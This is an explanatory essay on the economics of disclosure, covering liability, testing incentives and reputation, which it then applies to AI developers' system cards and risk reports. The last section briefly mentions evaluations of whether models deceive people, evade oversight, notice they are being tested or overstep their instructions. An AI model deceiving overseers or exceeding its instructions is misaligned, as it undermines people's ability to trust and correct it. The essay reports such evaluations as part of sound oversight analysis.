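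Marwaha's results complicate this explanation because they also concern warnings. Marwaha measured litigation risk by the chance that a randomly drawn panel of three appeal judges would have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents, assuming that such panels are less friendly to business. Companies used more complex language in their risk sections where that chance was higher, especially if they had bad news. Companies with more complex risk sections also had a larger gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell their shares, which suggests that some investors knew more than others.

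Nelson and Pritchard studied companies that chose whether to give warnings, whereas since 2005 the US securities regulator has required a risk section from all but the smaller companies. Marwaha's measures of complexity are also open to question. One is sentence length, but the other two depend on how many different words a company uses, and a company that describes its own risks in detail will use more different words than one that copies standard phrases. The wider gap in share prices suggests that the extra words didn't help investors much, though complicated risks might both make reports complex and puzzle investors.

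Rule 10b-5 covers both false statements and misleading omissions, so a ruling that makes lawsuits harder to win reduces the legal risk of saying too much and of saying too little. Companies that had been hedging their claims can then be more exact, and those that had been publishing early warnings to forestall lawsuits can stop. The overall effect depends on which risk had worried managers more.

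Ma's model gives another reason to expect mixed findings. Stricter liability makes disclosures more precise up to a point, then less precise, so two studies could find opposite effects and both be right. But this explanation would fit almost any pair of results unless researchers could tell independently which side of that point the companies were on. A proper test would compare the width of forecast ranges at several known levels of liability, which none of these studies did.

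Rulings that reduce litigation risk may also be weak evidence of how liability affects hedging. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies add cautionary language when their risk of a lawsuit rises but don't remove it when the risk falls. Keeping an existing warning has almost no downside, and a lawyer who deletes one may have to explain why. This reluctance to remove warnings could be why Wang found no change in uncertain wording after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. It would also make warnings pile up even if average risk stayed the same. In Badawi and Baker's sample, the average risk section grew from about 4,500 words in 2007 to over 16,000 in 2021, while the share of factual sentences fell from 56% to 48%.

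## Choosing what to find out

Sellers often decide for themselves whether to test a product and how thoroughly. They know what they will have to do with the results, so a duty to disclose also affects how much they find out.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose every seller can test its product for free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that a silent seller could have tested, and they assume the worst, so sellers test and disclose. Now suppose sellers must disclose any result they have, and all of them obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay it the average, 0.5. Since a tested product also sells for 0.5 on average, the seller has no reason to test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) call it paradoxical that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

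*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) studies tests that cost money, and *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, gives a simple version with two levels of quality. Suppose that, in the running example, a test costs 0.1 for three in four sellers and 0.5 for the rest. Under a duty to disclose, nobody tests, because a test costs money and brings in nothing on average.

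If disclosure is voluntary, a seller can show a good result and hide a bad one. Sellers with the cheap test use it, but buyers can't tell which sellers have tested, so a seller who discloses nothing gets a price of 1/3, the same as when three in four sellers happened to be informed. Testing raises a seller's expected income from 0.33 to 0.56, a gain of 0.22, which is more than the cheap test costs and less than the expensive one.

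Under voluntary disclosure the average seller spends 0.075 on tests, but buyers pay 0.5 on average under either rule, so all this testing is wasted. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too strong an incentive to acquire information.

Some information is useful as well as profitable, because an owner who knows x can put the product to better use. Suppose this adds 0.05 to the product's value on average. Under a duty to disclose, a seller that tests gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, so it tests exactly when the test costs less than the information is worth. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that this holds only if the seller can charge for the whole increase. By contrast, Shavell concludes that buyers who investigate may need the freedom to stay silent. A mining company would have little reason to survey land if it had to tell the landowners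 what it found.

### Who pays for the harm

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) is more favourable to voluntary disclosure. In its model, information about risk affects how many people buy the product, and the firm usually can't capture all of the information's benefit.

In an example of the model with invented figures, a firm has 100 potential buyers, whose valuations of the product, if it is harmless, are spread evenly from €0 to €100. The product costs nothing to make. The expected harm from each unit is either €0 or €80, with equal chances, and at first the buyers bear it themselves.

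If buyers know the product is harmless, the firm's most profitable price is €50, at which it sells 50 units and earns €2,500. If they know it is harmful, the firm charges €10, sells 10 units and earns €100. If nobody has tested it, buyers expect €40 of harm, and the firm charges €30, sells 30 units and earns €900. Under a duty to disclose, a test therefore raises expected profit from €900 to €1,300. The test is worth €400 to the firm but €600 to the firm and its buyers together, so the firm may skip a worthwhile test if it costs between €400 and €600.

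Suppose disclosure is voluntary and only three in four firms can test. Buyers expect €64 of harm from the product of a firm that discloses nothing, so that firm makes a profit of €324. A test is now worth €1,088 to a firm, partly because the firm can hide a bad result and partly because buyers are suspicious of firms that disclose nothing. The table gives the total gain to firms and buyers, per firm, after the cost of testing.

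| Cost of a test | Duty to disclose | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| €300 | €1,575 | €1,485 |
| €420 | €1,350 (nobody tests) | €1,395 |
| €600 | €1,350 (nobody tests) | €1,260 |

When a test costs €300, firms that can test do so under either rule, so a duty to disclose gives buyers more information. At €420, firms test only if they may hide bad results, and the good news they publish is worth the expense. At €600, firms still test only if they may hide bad results, but the good news is no longer worth the expense. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they found no simple condition that determines which one is. Voluntary disclosure also harms some buyers at all three prices, since people who buy a product whose maker hid a bad result lose €7 each on average.

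Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. If courts set the standard at the efficient level, meeting it is cheaper than paying damages, so firms meet it and pay nothing. Buyers still bear the harm, and the comparison between the two disclosure rules is the same as with no liability.

Under *strict liability*, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation will pay as much for a harmful product as for a harmless one, so the firm has no reason to publish a test result or to hide it. It treats the expected harm as a cost. If it knows the product is harmless, it charges €50 and sells 50 units; if it knows the product is harmful, it charges €90 and sells 10; and if it hasn't tested, it charges €70 and sells 30. Its profits are the same as under a duty to disclose, so a test is worth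 €400 to the firm whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Buyers don't see the bad result, but the higher price leads them to buy less. Strict liability doesn't produce the extra testing in the middle row of the table, however, because the firm gains nothing by hiding a result.

This equivalence holds only if injured buyers recover their whole loss, which means that they can show the product caused the injury and that the firm can pay. Buyers must also be unable to reduce the risk themselves. If a drug is safer when taken with food, patients need to know that, even if the maker will pay for any side effects. Polinsky and Shavell note that fully compensated buyers would take too little care, so the law would have to deny damages to careless ones. The firm would then want to disclose even bad news, because it pays for the harm and also loses sales when buyers take the wrong precautions.

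If the harm fell on bystanders instead of buyers, buyers would pay no more for a harmless product. Without liability, a test would then be worth nothing to the firm under either disclosure rule. Under strict liability, it would still be worth €400.

### When the price reveals safety

In practice, victims usually bear some of their losses. Daughety and Reinganum study this case in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*. In their model, a firm already knows whether its product is safe, and can either pay to prove it or let buyers infer it from the price.

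In an example with the same 100 buyers, a safe version of the product costs €10 to make and does no harm, while an unsafe version costs nothing to make and does €20 of expected harm. If buyers could see that a product was safe, its maker would charge €55 and earn €2,025.

| | Firm pays none of the harm | Firm pays €18 of the €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price that signals safety | €80 | €50 |
| Units a safe firm sells at that price | 20 | 50 |
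| Profit of a safe firm that signals | €1,400 | €2,000 |
| Profit of an unsafe firm | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| Most a safe firm would pay for proof | €625 | €25 |

Without liability, the safe firm has to charge a high price to show that its product is safe. An unsafe firm that copied its price of €80 would earn €1,600, no more than it can earn honestly. A high price reduces sales, and the unsafe firm loses more on each lost sale because its product is cheaper to make. With heavy liability, the unsafe product costs more to sell, so a low price signals safety.

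Liability therefore affects whether there is too little proof or too much. In the first column, proof would be worth about €1,440 to the firm and buyers together, but the firm will pay only €625 for it. In the second column, proof lets the firm raise its price from €50 to €55, which costs buyers more than the firm gains, even if proof is free. Heavier liability can reduce the number of published safety reports without leaving buyers less informed, so that number is a poor measure of how much buyers know.

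In the first column, firms also have a reason not to make safe products, because unsafe firms earn more. A duty to disclose would reverse this, which Daughety and Reinganum count as a further benefit of the duty when liability is low.

Buyers have to know a lot about costs and liability to read these prices correctly. Daughety and Reinganum find that if a few buyers naively assume every product is safe, the safe firm can stand out with a less extreme price, so it has less reason to pay for proof.

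### Why the best measurement can be coarse

A regulator can influence what sellers learn by prescribing the measurement. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso (2021), in *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, ask how precise the measurement should be when sellers can hide a bad result by claiming to have none. In their model, the regulator chooses the measurement before anyone knows the asset's value, and wants the market to be as well informed as possible. The best measurement is coarse at the worst reported outcome if and only if sellers face a penalty for withholding or a cost of disclosing.

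The result depends on the *marginal discloser*, the seller that is only just willing to disclose. With exact measurement and three in four sellers informed, this is the seller whose product is worth 1/3. A regulator could try to get more disclosure by replacing all exact figures between 0.2 and 0.5 with a single grade. Products with that grade are worth 0.35 on average. If informed sellers below 0.2 stay silent along with the uninformed sellers, products sold without disclosure also fetch 0.35, so sellers with the grade are just willing to show it. The share of informed sellers who hide their results falls from 33% to 20%.

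But buyers pay 0.35 with or without the grade, so they learn nothing from it. They are as badly informed as if every seller below 0.5 had stayed silent, and their average squared error rises from 0.037 to 0.038. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that, without penalties or disclosure costs, no coarse measurement does better than an exact one.

If an informed seller that stays silent now expects a penalty of 0.05, its product still sells for 0.35, but it keeps only 0.30. The grade now has to be worth only 0.30 on average, so it can run from 0.2 to 0.4. Buyers pay less for a graded product than for a silent seller's, which means the grade is informative. Sellers accept the lower price to avoid the penalty.

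With exact figures, the same penalty moves the threshold only to 0.285, as in the earlier example of a fixed penalty. The coarse grade moves it to 0.2, and the extra disclosure slightly outweighs the lost detail. In this example, that reduces the average squared error by about half a percent. As penalties become very large, concealment disappears and exact measurement is best again.

A disclosure cost has a similar effect. Disclosing the grade must then raise the price enough to cover the cost, so buyers can again learn something from the grade.

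This coarseness differs from the vague wording that liability for false statements can produce, because here the seller doesn't know the exact figure either, so nobody can extract it from the seller's files. The argument also relies on a regulator that picks the measurement in advance and in public. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that if sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also finds that a regulator could make such a market work better, and reduce spending on tests, by raising the standard for a pass.

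### When finer evidence costs more

In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022), a seller can design any test it likes, though finer tests cost more. It then decides whether to pay a third party to certify the finding. The seller always chooses a test with at most two possible findings, a good one that it certifies and a bad one that it doesn't, because a more detailed test would cost more without raising the average price.

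In the running example, suppose certification costs 0.1 and testing costs almost nothing. The seller then learns only whether x is above 0.2. More detail would benefit only the buyers, so even a negligible cost deters the seller from finding it out. Certified products sell for 0.6, and the rest for 0.1. Buyers' average squared error is 0.043, whereas it would be 0.0007 if the seller already knew x exactly.

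Buyers can be better off when sellers have to pay for certification. The fee gives the seller a reason to test, since it would rather not pay to certify a bad product. If certification is free, the seller runs no test and has its lack of evidence certified, which brings in 0.5. In a version where learning x exactly would cost about 0.017, sellers gather evidence only if the fee is between 0.05 and 0.45.

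Buyers can also end up less informed when they can see what the seller investigates. The seller then investigates nothing, says nothing and gets 0.5, because buyers saw that it didn't look and so believe it is ignorant. When buyers can't see whether it has looked, the seller is tempted to test in secret. A public record of tests would help buyers interpret silence in Dye's model, but here it can remove the reason to test.

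### Honest ignorance and chosen ignorance

A duty to disclose what one knows does not cover what one has avoided learning. An outsider trying to tell whether a seller avoided learning something can start with what the seller had reason to suspect. In Bar-Gill and Porat's example, an owner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor would settle the question, but an owner who would have to disclose the answer may prefer not to hire one.

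Suppose half of owners have seen warning signs and have houses worth 0.3 on average, while the other half have seen none and have houses worth 0.7 on average. Buyers can't see the signs, and owners must disclose any survey. If a survey costs 0.1, owners who have seen no signs will commission one, because 0.7 − 0.1 is more than the 0.5 that an average unsurveyed house would fetch. Buyers can then conclude that anyone without a survey has seen warning signs. If a survey costs 0.5, nobody commissions one, so buyers learn nothing from its absence. Skipping a test is therefore most suspicious when the test is cheap and a seller who expected a good result would have gained by taking it.

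If an outsider offers to pay for the test, its cost is no longer an innocent reason for the owner to refuse. An owner who still refuses probably expects bad news, unless the test would also reveal something else worth keeping private.

How to interpret a seller's silence also depends on the disclosure rule. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller that could have tested cheaply has probably done so and is hiding the result. If disclosure is mandatory and the duty is well enforced, that seller's silence more likely means that it never tested.

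Bar-Gill and Porat consider what happens if the buyer asks, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, asking turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. The question can expose a hidden result, but a seller that never investigated can honestly say no. To detect chosen ignorance, the buyer would do better to ask what the seller had noticed before it decided not to test.

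A firm's claim that it knows nothing may be hard to check. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify it, but the state may be able to find out whether it's true, because it can demand documents and compel testimony under oath. Internal records could show whether staff proposed a test that managers turned down, and why.

A regulator can also require the test itself. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could control testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose everything they know, since the disclosure requirement could no longer discourage testing. But regulators know too little to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A mattress maker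 that runs only the required test has complied with the rule, and its test report alone can't show whether it had reason to worry about the smoke.

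## Reputation and legal liability compared

A firm that misleads its customers risks a lawsuit and the loss of their future business. The threat of losing customers can keep the firm honest even when nobody could prove a case in court. Economists disagree about how far this threat makes liability law unnecessary.

### Building trust in order to spend it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a party who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can earn that trust only by behaving reliably. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated advice, describes Sobel's sender as either a "friend" who wants what the receiver wants or an "enemy" who wants the opposite. An enemy may tell the truth for a time to pass for a friend.

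A two-year example with invented figures shows why. A dealer sells one machine this year and a bigger one next year. Each is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound machine is worth 1 this year and 10 next year, and a faulty one is worth nothing. Only the dealer knows before the sale whether a machine is sound, and buyers find out afterward. Half of dealers always tell the truth, and the other half say whatever earns them the most.

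Next year is the last, so opportunistic dealers will call every machine sound then. If buyers still think the dealer has an even chance of being honest, they give a machine described as sound a two-in-three chance of being sound and pay 6.67. If they caught the dealer lying this year, they ignore the claim and pay the average, 5. Lying about a faulty machine this year therefore gains the dealer 1 now and loses 1.67 next year. So opportunists tell the truth this year, and next year those with a faulty machine sell it for 6.67.

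Buyers can't tell the two kinds of dealer apart after the first year, because neither kind lies that year. If next year's machine were worth less than six times as much as this year's, at least some opportunists would lie straight away. Reputation is a weak restraint on a sender that is about to leave the market or has one unusually profitable lie to tell.

### What the receiver has to observe later

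A single lie exposes the dealer in this example because honest dealers never make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to senders whose private information is noisy. A false announcement may then be an honest error, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose a dealer sells many machines of equal value, and its inspections are right 80% of the time. When a machine fails inspection, the dealer still calls it sound one time in ten. Buyers who see how every machine turns out would need a record of about 240 machines, on average, before the evidence favoured dishonesty by ten to one. If the dealer lied about every machine that failed inspection, they would need only three or four.

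Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, finds a more hopeful result for a manager who repeatedly tells an investor things that the investor can't verify at the time. If they meet only once, the manager communicates nothing. If they meet repeatedly, the manager almost always tells the truth, provided that three conditions hold:

- The manager is patient enough. If trust is worth 1 a year, a sender that values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's loses 9 when it loses that trust for good. A sender that values it at 50% loses only 1.
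- The later accounting report is a good enough guide to whether the manager told the truth.
- The investor judges the manager over a long enough period. An honest dealer with the inspections above would be wrong about roughly 20 in every 100 machines it called sound, and one that called everything sound would be wrong about 50. Over four machines, luck could easily hide the difference.

Company reports offer some indirect evidence. Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch (2016), in *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers*, model a manager who must raise money from new investors in every period. In the model, even an opportunistic manager may keep her forecasts accurate if the firm is profitable or hard for outsiders to assess, because such a firm has more to lose when investors stop believing it. In US annual reports, companies without a credit rating made more forward-looking statements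 when they were more profitable or needed more finance. The link was much weaker among rated companies, which outsiders can assess more easily. This pattern fits the model, but a count of statements doesn't show whether they were accurate.

### One condition for both threats

Suppose a lie gains G and comes to light with probability d. Telling it doesn't pay if

G ≤ d × (what the sender loses when the lie comes to light)

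The loss can be future trade, a legal penalty or both. With G = 10 and d = 0.01, it must be at least 1,000. A firm that earns 100 a year from its customers' trust, and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, would lose 900 if those customers left for good, so the legal penalty would have to be at least 100.

A d of 0.01 is easy to reach when harm is rare and hard to trace. If a hidden flaw causes an accident one time in ten, and investigators trace one such accident in ten to the flaw, one lie in a hundred comes to light. Other complications raise the loss needed:

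| Circumstances, with G = 10 and d = 0.01 | Loss needed for deterrence |
|---|---|
| The lie comes to light at once | 1,000 |
| It comes to light after ten years, and the sender values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's | 2,868 |
| It comes to light at once, but five equal firms share the loss of trust | 5,000 in trade across the industry |

Delay weakens the threat of both reputational damage and legal liability, but a court can add interest to an award, while customers can only withhold future business. The executive who approved the claim may also have left the firm by the time it proves false. A personal legal penalty is more likely to affect her in her next job than lost business at her old firm.

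A firm can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth 300, including its future profits, legal penalties and lost business together can cost it at most 300. It will tell a lie that gains it 10 unless the chance of exposure is at least one in thirty, and raising the fine from 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't change this. Better detection would deter lying, as would penalties for the people who run the firm.

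When customers can't tell firms apart, a liar's rivals bear most of the lost trade, while a legal penalty can fall on the liar alone. Baniak, Guse and Grajzl (2014), in *Producer Liability and Competition Policy When Firms Are Bound by a Common Industry Reputation*, compare strict liability with no liability in such an industry. They find that a firm's incentive to take precautions depends on market structure, unlike in the traditional model of product liability. By the inequality above, a monopolist would bear the whole loss of trust, and a firm with nineteen equal rivals would bear a twentieth of it.

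A regulator can also reduce G, the gain from making a false statement. Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, restricting insiders' trading may be necessary to protect the information in market prices. An insider who can't trade on a false announcement gains less by making it, even if nobody discovers the lie.

### Proof and suspicion

The value of d can differ between the two threats because customers don't need proof to leave a firm. They can leave after a rumour, a pattern of small disappointments or an evasive answer. A court needs evidence, usually about particular words or a fact the firm had a duty to disclose.

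Eilat and Neeman (2023) distinguish lying from deceiving, since a lie may deceive no one and a sender can deceive without lying. They argue that one can judge deception only against what the receiver expected, because a receiver who never believed the sender can't have been deceived. In the earlier example of costly lying, buyers corrected for the exaggeration, so most sellers lied without deceiving. The leaflet that reported five passes chosen from ten tests deceived some readers with true statements. Customers who feel misled already know what they understood a claim to mean, but a court has to work it out.

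Customers can punish vagueness too. In the boiler example, the engineer's only reason to give a range instead of the slogan "built to last" was that the slogan would lose customers' trust. When lawyers push a firm towards empty wording, its readers' impatience may be the main pressure on it to be specific.

But honest senders also come under suspicion. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but might look biased. An engineer who truthfully reports that a chemical plant is safe may look as if its owner had paid her. If she cares enough about seeming independent, she will warn of danger whatever she finds, so her warnings will be uninformative. Morris shows that wanting people to listen to her useful advice in future can be enough to make an adviser care this much. A court that punishes only proven falsehoods gives her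 no reason to warn of danger when she finds none, though she might still worry about being honestly mistaken.

Reputation can also give a sender more freedom to misbehave. In Schottmüller's *Why competent advisers are fired* (2016), a decision maker dismisses advisers who seem incompetent. As an adviser's reputation for competence improves, he is less likely to be dismissed and more tempted to push his own agenda. By contrast, *The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of US car recalls from 1975 to 1999, found support for the view that a good reputation can be a disadvantage when defects appear, because customers expected better. The two findings concern different kinds of failure, since a recall is public and plainly the maker's problem, while bad advice from a respected adviser can pass for bad luck.

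### Whether law replaces reputation or supports it

Sometimes neither liability nor reputation is needed to make a firm take care. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, begin with an ideal case in which buyers can see how much care a firm takes and know the risks as well as the firm does. If care costs $5 per unit and prevents $8 of expected harm, buyers will pay $8 more for a careful firm's product, so the firm takes care. Making the firm liable would only add legal costs. The argument fails when buyers can't see how much care the firm takes and have to rely on what it tells them.

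Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that product liability is expensive and that reputation and regulation could provide much of the same incentive for safety at lower cost. Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2016) reply in *Product Liability versus Reputation* that reputation is costly too. Careful firms sometimes have accidents, and customers who can't tell bad luck from carelessness have to punish both. When customers boycott a careful firm, both sides lose trade that would have benefited them.

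This example of their model uses invented figures to show how the two forces combine. A customer pays a firm 15 a year, and the firm can spend 10 of that on care. An accident is certain if the firm takes no care and has a 10% chance if it does. An accident costs the customer 20. The firm values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The customer can't see whether the firm took care, so she stops buying for a fixed number of years after any accident.

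With no law, a three-year boycott is too short to stop the firm from saving the 10. A four-year boycott is long enough, but a careful firm then spends four of every fourteen years without trade.

Now suppose a court makes a careless firm pay the full 20 after one accident in four, and never blames a careful firm. Damages alone would not deter carelessness, because the firm would save 10 and expect to pay 5, but they would shorten the boycott needed to deter it.

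| | Shortest boycott that works | Years a careful firm spends without trade |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 4 years after any accident | 29% |
| Reputation and liability | 2 years after any accident | 17% |
| The same, and the customer sees the court's decisions | 7 years after a finding of carelessness, otherwise none | 0% |

In the second row, liability replaces part of the boycott, so the two are substitutes. They become complements if the firm is less patient. If it values next year's income at only 70% of this year's, even a permanent boycott alone can't make it careful, and a customer who understands this never buys. The same damages plus a four-year boycott do make it careful, so customers buy, which gives the firm future trade to lose in a boycott.

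Ganuza and colleagues find that negligence rules shorten boycotts more than strict liability does, because a careful firm pays nothing under negligence and so gains more from being careful. Court errors in either direction make longer boycotts necessary. Ganuza and colleagues don't measure what the legal system costs, so they don't claim to settle whether product liability is worth having. Their model is about care, but the reasoning also applies to honesty if "care" is read as telling the truth and "accident" as a claim that proves wrong, since honest claims sometimes prove wrong just as careful firms sometimes have accidents.

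The last row of the table depends on customers hearing about court decisions and understanding them. Ganuza and colleagues leave open how often this happens, because trials take years and firms often settle on confidential terms. In *Reputation and Litigation*, a preliminary draft by Baker and Choi (2013), lawsuits are the only way later customers learn about earlier failures. Lawsuits cost money and boycotts prevent worthwhile trades, so a firm may choose to combine them even when either would work alone.

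The liability rule also affects how much customers learn. Under strict liability, a judgment shows only that the product was bad, while a finding of negligence shows that the firm was careless. Baker and Choi find that strict liability can still be the better rule if careful firms hardly ever make bad products, or if courts often misjudge how careful a firm was. Jacob and Shapira's *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* also challenges economists' usual preference for strict liability by considering the information that liability rules produce.

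When customers also punish firms, more liability doesn't always mean more safety. Manna, De Chiara and colleagues study an online platform that polices its own sellers, and find that making the platform liable can have both positive and negative effects on investment in safety. Artigot, Ganuza and colleagues (2016), in *Product liability should reward firm transparency*, argue that courts should consider how open a firm was about quality and safety, even when its openness isn't evidence of whether the product was defective. This would give firms a legal reason to provide customers with the information that reputation depends on.

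In most of these models, the victim is a customer, who can stop buying. Bystanders have no purchases to stop, so unless customers care about them, only the law penalizes firms for misleading claims about bystanders' safety. Daughety and Reinganum report that Polinsky and Shavell would make firms liable only for harm to third parties, because customers' own expected losses already reduce the price they will pay. Goldberg and Zipursky object that the two groups can be hard to separate, as when a smoker's family breathes the smoke at home.

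## AI risk assessments that outsiders cannot check

Customers can punish a firm for misleading them only if they find out, and outsiders have few ways to test much of what AI developers publish about risk. The main document is the *system card*, which a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, break into computers or speed up AI research. It also covers how well the safeguards hold, whether the model deceives people or evades oversight, and how good it is at ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same topics and adds chapters on medical answers and factual errors.

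### Who could check what

| Who could check the claim | Example from Anthropic | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the model | Fable 5.1's scores on public coding benchmarks | Astra's score on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers |
| An invited evaluator | how much a version without safeguards helps experts plan a biological attack | how often Astra's private reasoning mentions that it is being tested |
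| Only the developer | whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's own research | how often Astra overstepped its instructions when OpenAI re-ran part of 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks |

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card itself. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, and only vetted customers can use Mythos directly. When Fable's filters flag a request about hacking, an older model usually answers instead, so ordinary customers can't repeat the hacking tests Anthropic ran on Mythos.

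Keeping test data secret sometimes makes a test better. The company Dyno Therapeutics tested Mythos 5.1 on unpublished genetic sequences, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But nobody can repeat the test without Dyno's data.

Some of the most important claims are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its researchers is that its staff used the model every day and found that it fell short. Anthropic describes the failures in general terms but quotes no examples. It also withholds many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up its research.

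Invited evaluators can check some of what other outsiders cannot. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably can't fully automate research projects that last several weeks, which was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. But METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds.

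Economists do not seem to have published a formal model of how AI developers decide what to say about risk, so the disclosure models apply to them only by analogy. The closest formal work covers other topics. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses Grossman's and Milgrom's ideas to discuss how AI firms win users' trust, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI that can help both attackers and defenders.

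### Do outsiders know which tests the developer ran?

Anthropic names some tests that it skipped, such as its older automated tests of AI research skill, which it did not run on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Statements like this keep readers from assuming that a missing result is a hidden failure.

Readers still don't know how many results the developer had to choose from. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, while the capabilities chapter of the public card lists about three dozen. The two counts may not be comparable, since other chapters report further tests and METR's figure may include parts of larger benchmarks. Even so, METR could judge better than the public whether the published scores were more favorable than the full set.

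Dye's model, in which some sellers have no evidence to disclose, fits best when readers can't tell whether a developer ran a particular test. If readers know that the developer ran many tests and published only some of them, a closer comparison is the seller that ran ten tests and shows only five passes.

Several studies measure how complete developers' documents are. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Model cards are usually shorter than system cards. Over 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Some developers who left it out may have run no safety tests, so the omissions could reflect ignorance as well as concealment.

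*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that leading developers' public reporting on outside assessments is inconsistent, often gives little detail about methods, and by some analyses has become worse over time.

A high completeness score can also mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes such a score, warns that the score measures documentation and not the rigour of the tests. A developer could fill in every field after running only easy tests.

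### Can the developer prove its results?

A benchmark score is close to a verifiable message, but an overall judgement of risk is not. In July 2026 Anthropic described the alignment risk from Fable 5 (the risk that the model itself would act against human interests) as "very low". By September it rated this risk from its models as "low". It said incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Neither rating is a probability, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove either one wrong.

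These grades resemble the crane maker's ranges, which were all that a biased sender could credibly convey. They could also come from fear of liability, or from honest uncertainty about the exact figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take uncertainty seriously, noting that the European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods although experts don't agree on what those are. The methods that engineers use for nuclear plants assume that one can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model. If nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, a developer that says "low" isn't necessarily hiding a more exact figure.

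Developers also decide what the grades mean. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic's system card called this change a clarification even though it made the threshold harder to reach. In Escudé's model of certificates, buyers know the pass mark and the seller can't change it. If an AI developer can change its threshold, readers have to check that "below the threshold" means the same as in the last report.

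### Does detail reveal secrets or help attackers?

Anthropic says it redacted parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview because some passages could help people misuse AI and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's first full Risk Report, from February 2026, has an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted". This fits the economic model in which disclosure is costly, except that the cost here is probably highest for the most dangerous findings. For example, a developer can safely explain in full how its model failed to design a pathogen, but a full explanation of a successful design could help someone make the pathogen.

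In the running example, suppose that proving x costs 0.2 × (1 − x), so that proof is free for the safest product and costs 0.2 for the most dangerous. The average cost is 0.1, the same as the fixed cost in the earlier example, but the share of sellers who stay silent rises from 20% to 29%. More stay silent because the sellers who are undecided about disclosing have fairly dangerous products, so proof costs them more than average.

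The two reasons for redaction also differ in whom disclosure can hurt. A developer that reveals a trade secret loses money itself, while the victims of an attack may have nothing to do with the developer. The developer therefore has reason to hide too many trade secrets. It also has reason to hide too little of what would help attackers, unless it cares about the victims or might be liable to them. Readers can't tell from a blacked-out passage which reason applied.

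A trusted reviewer can check risk assessments using material withheld from the public. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed one section of the February 2026 report, drawing on a version that included five passages missing from the public one and on answers to more than two dozen questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests sharing fuller reports privately with evaluators or regulators.

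Disclosing details may help attackers less as AI improves. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that once AI makes it almost free to search for software flaws, attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it. That reasoning is less convincing for biological weapons, where attackers also need materials and laboratory skills.

### Does every developer want to look safe?

In the classic models, the sender always wants receivers to think better of it. With AI, the same fact can alarm a regulator and attract a customer. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released, and sells a security product that runs on it. The card's chapter on capabilities is about 40 pages long, and its chapter on catastrophic risks other than hacking is about 31.

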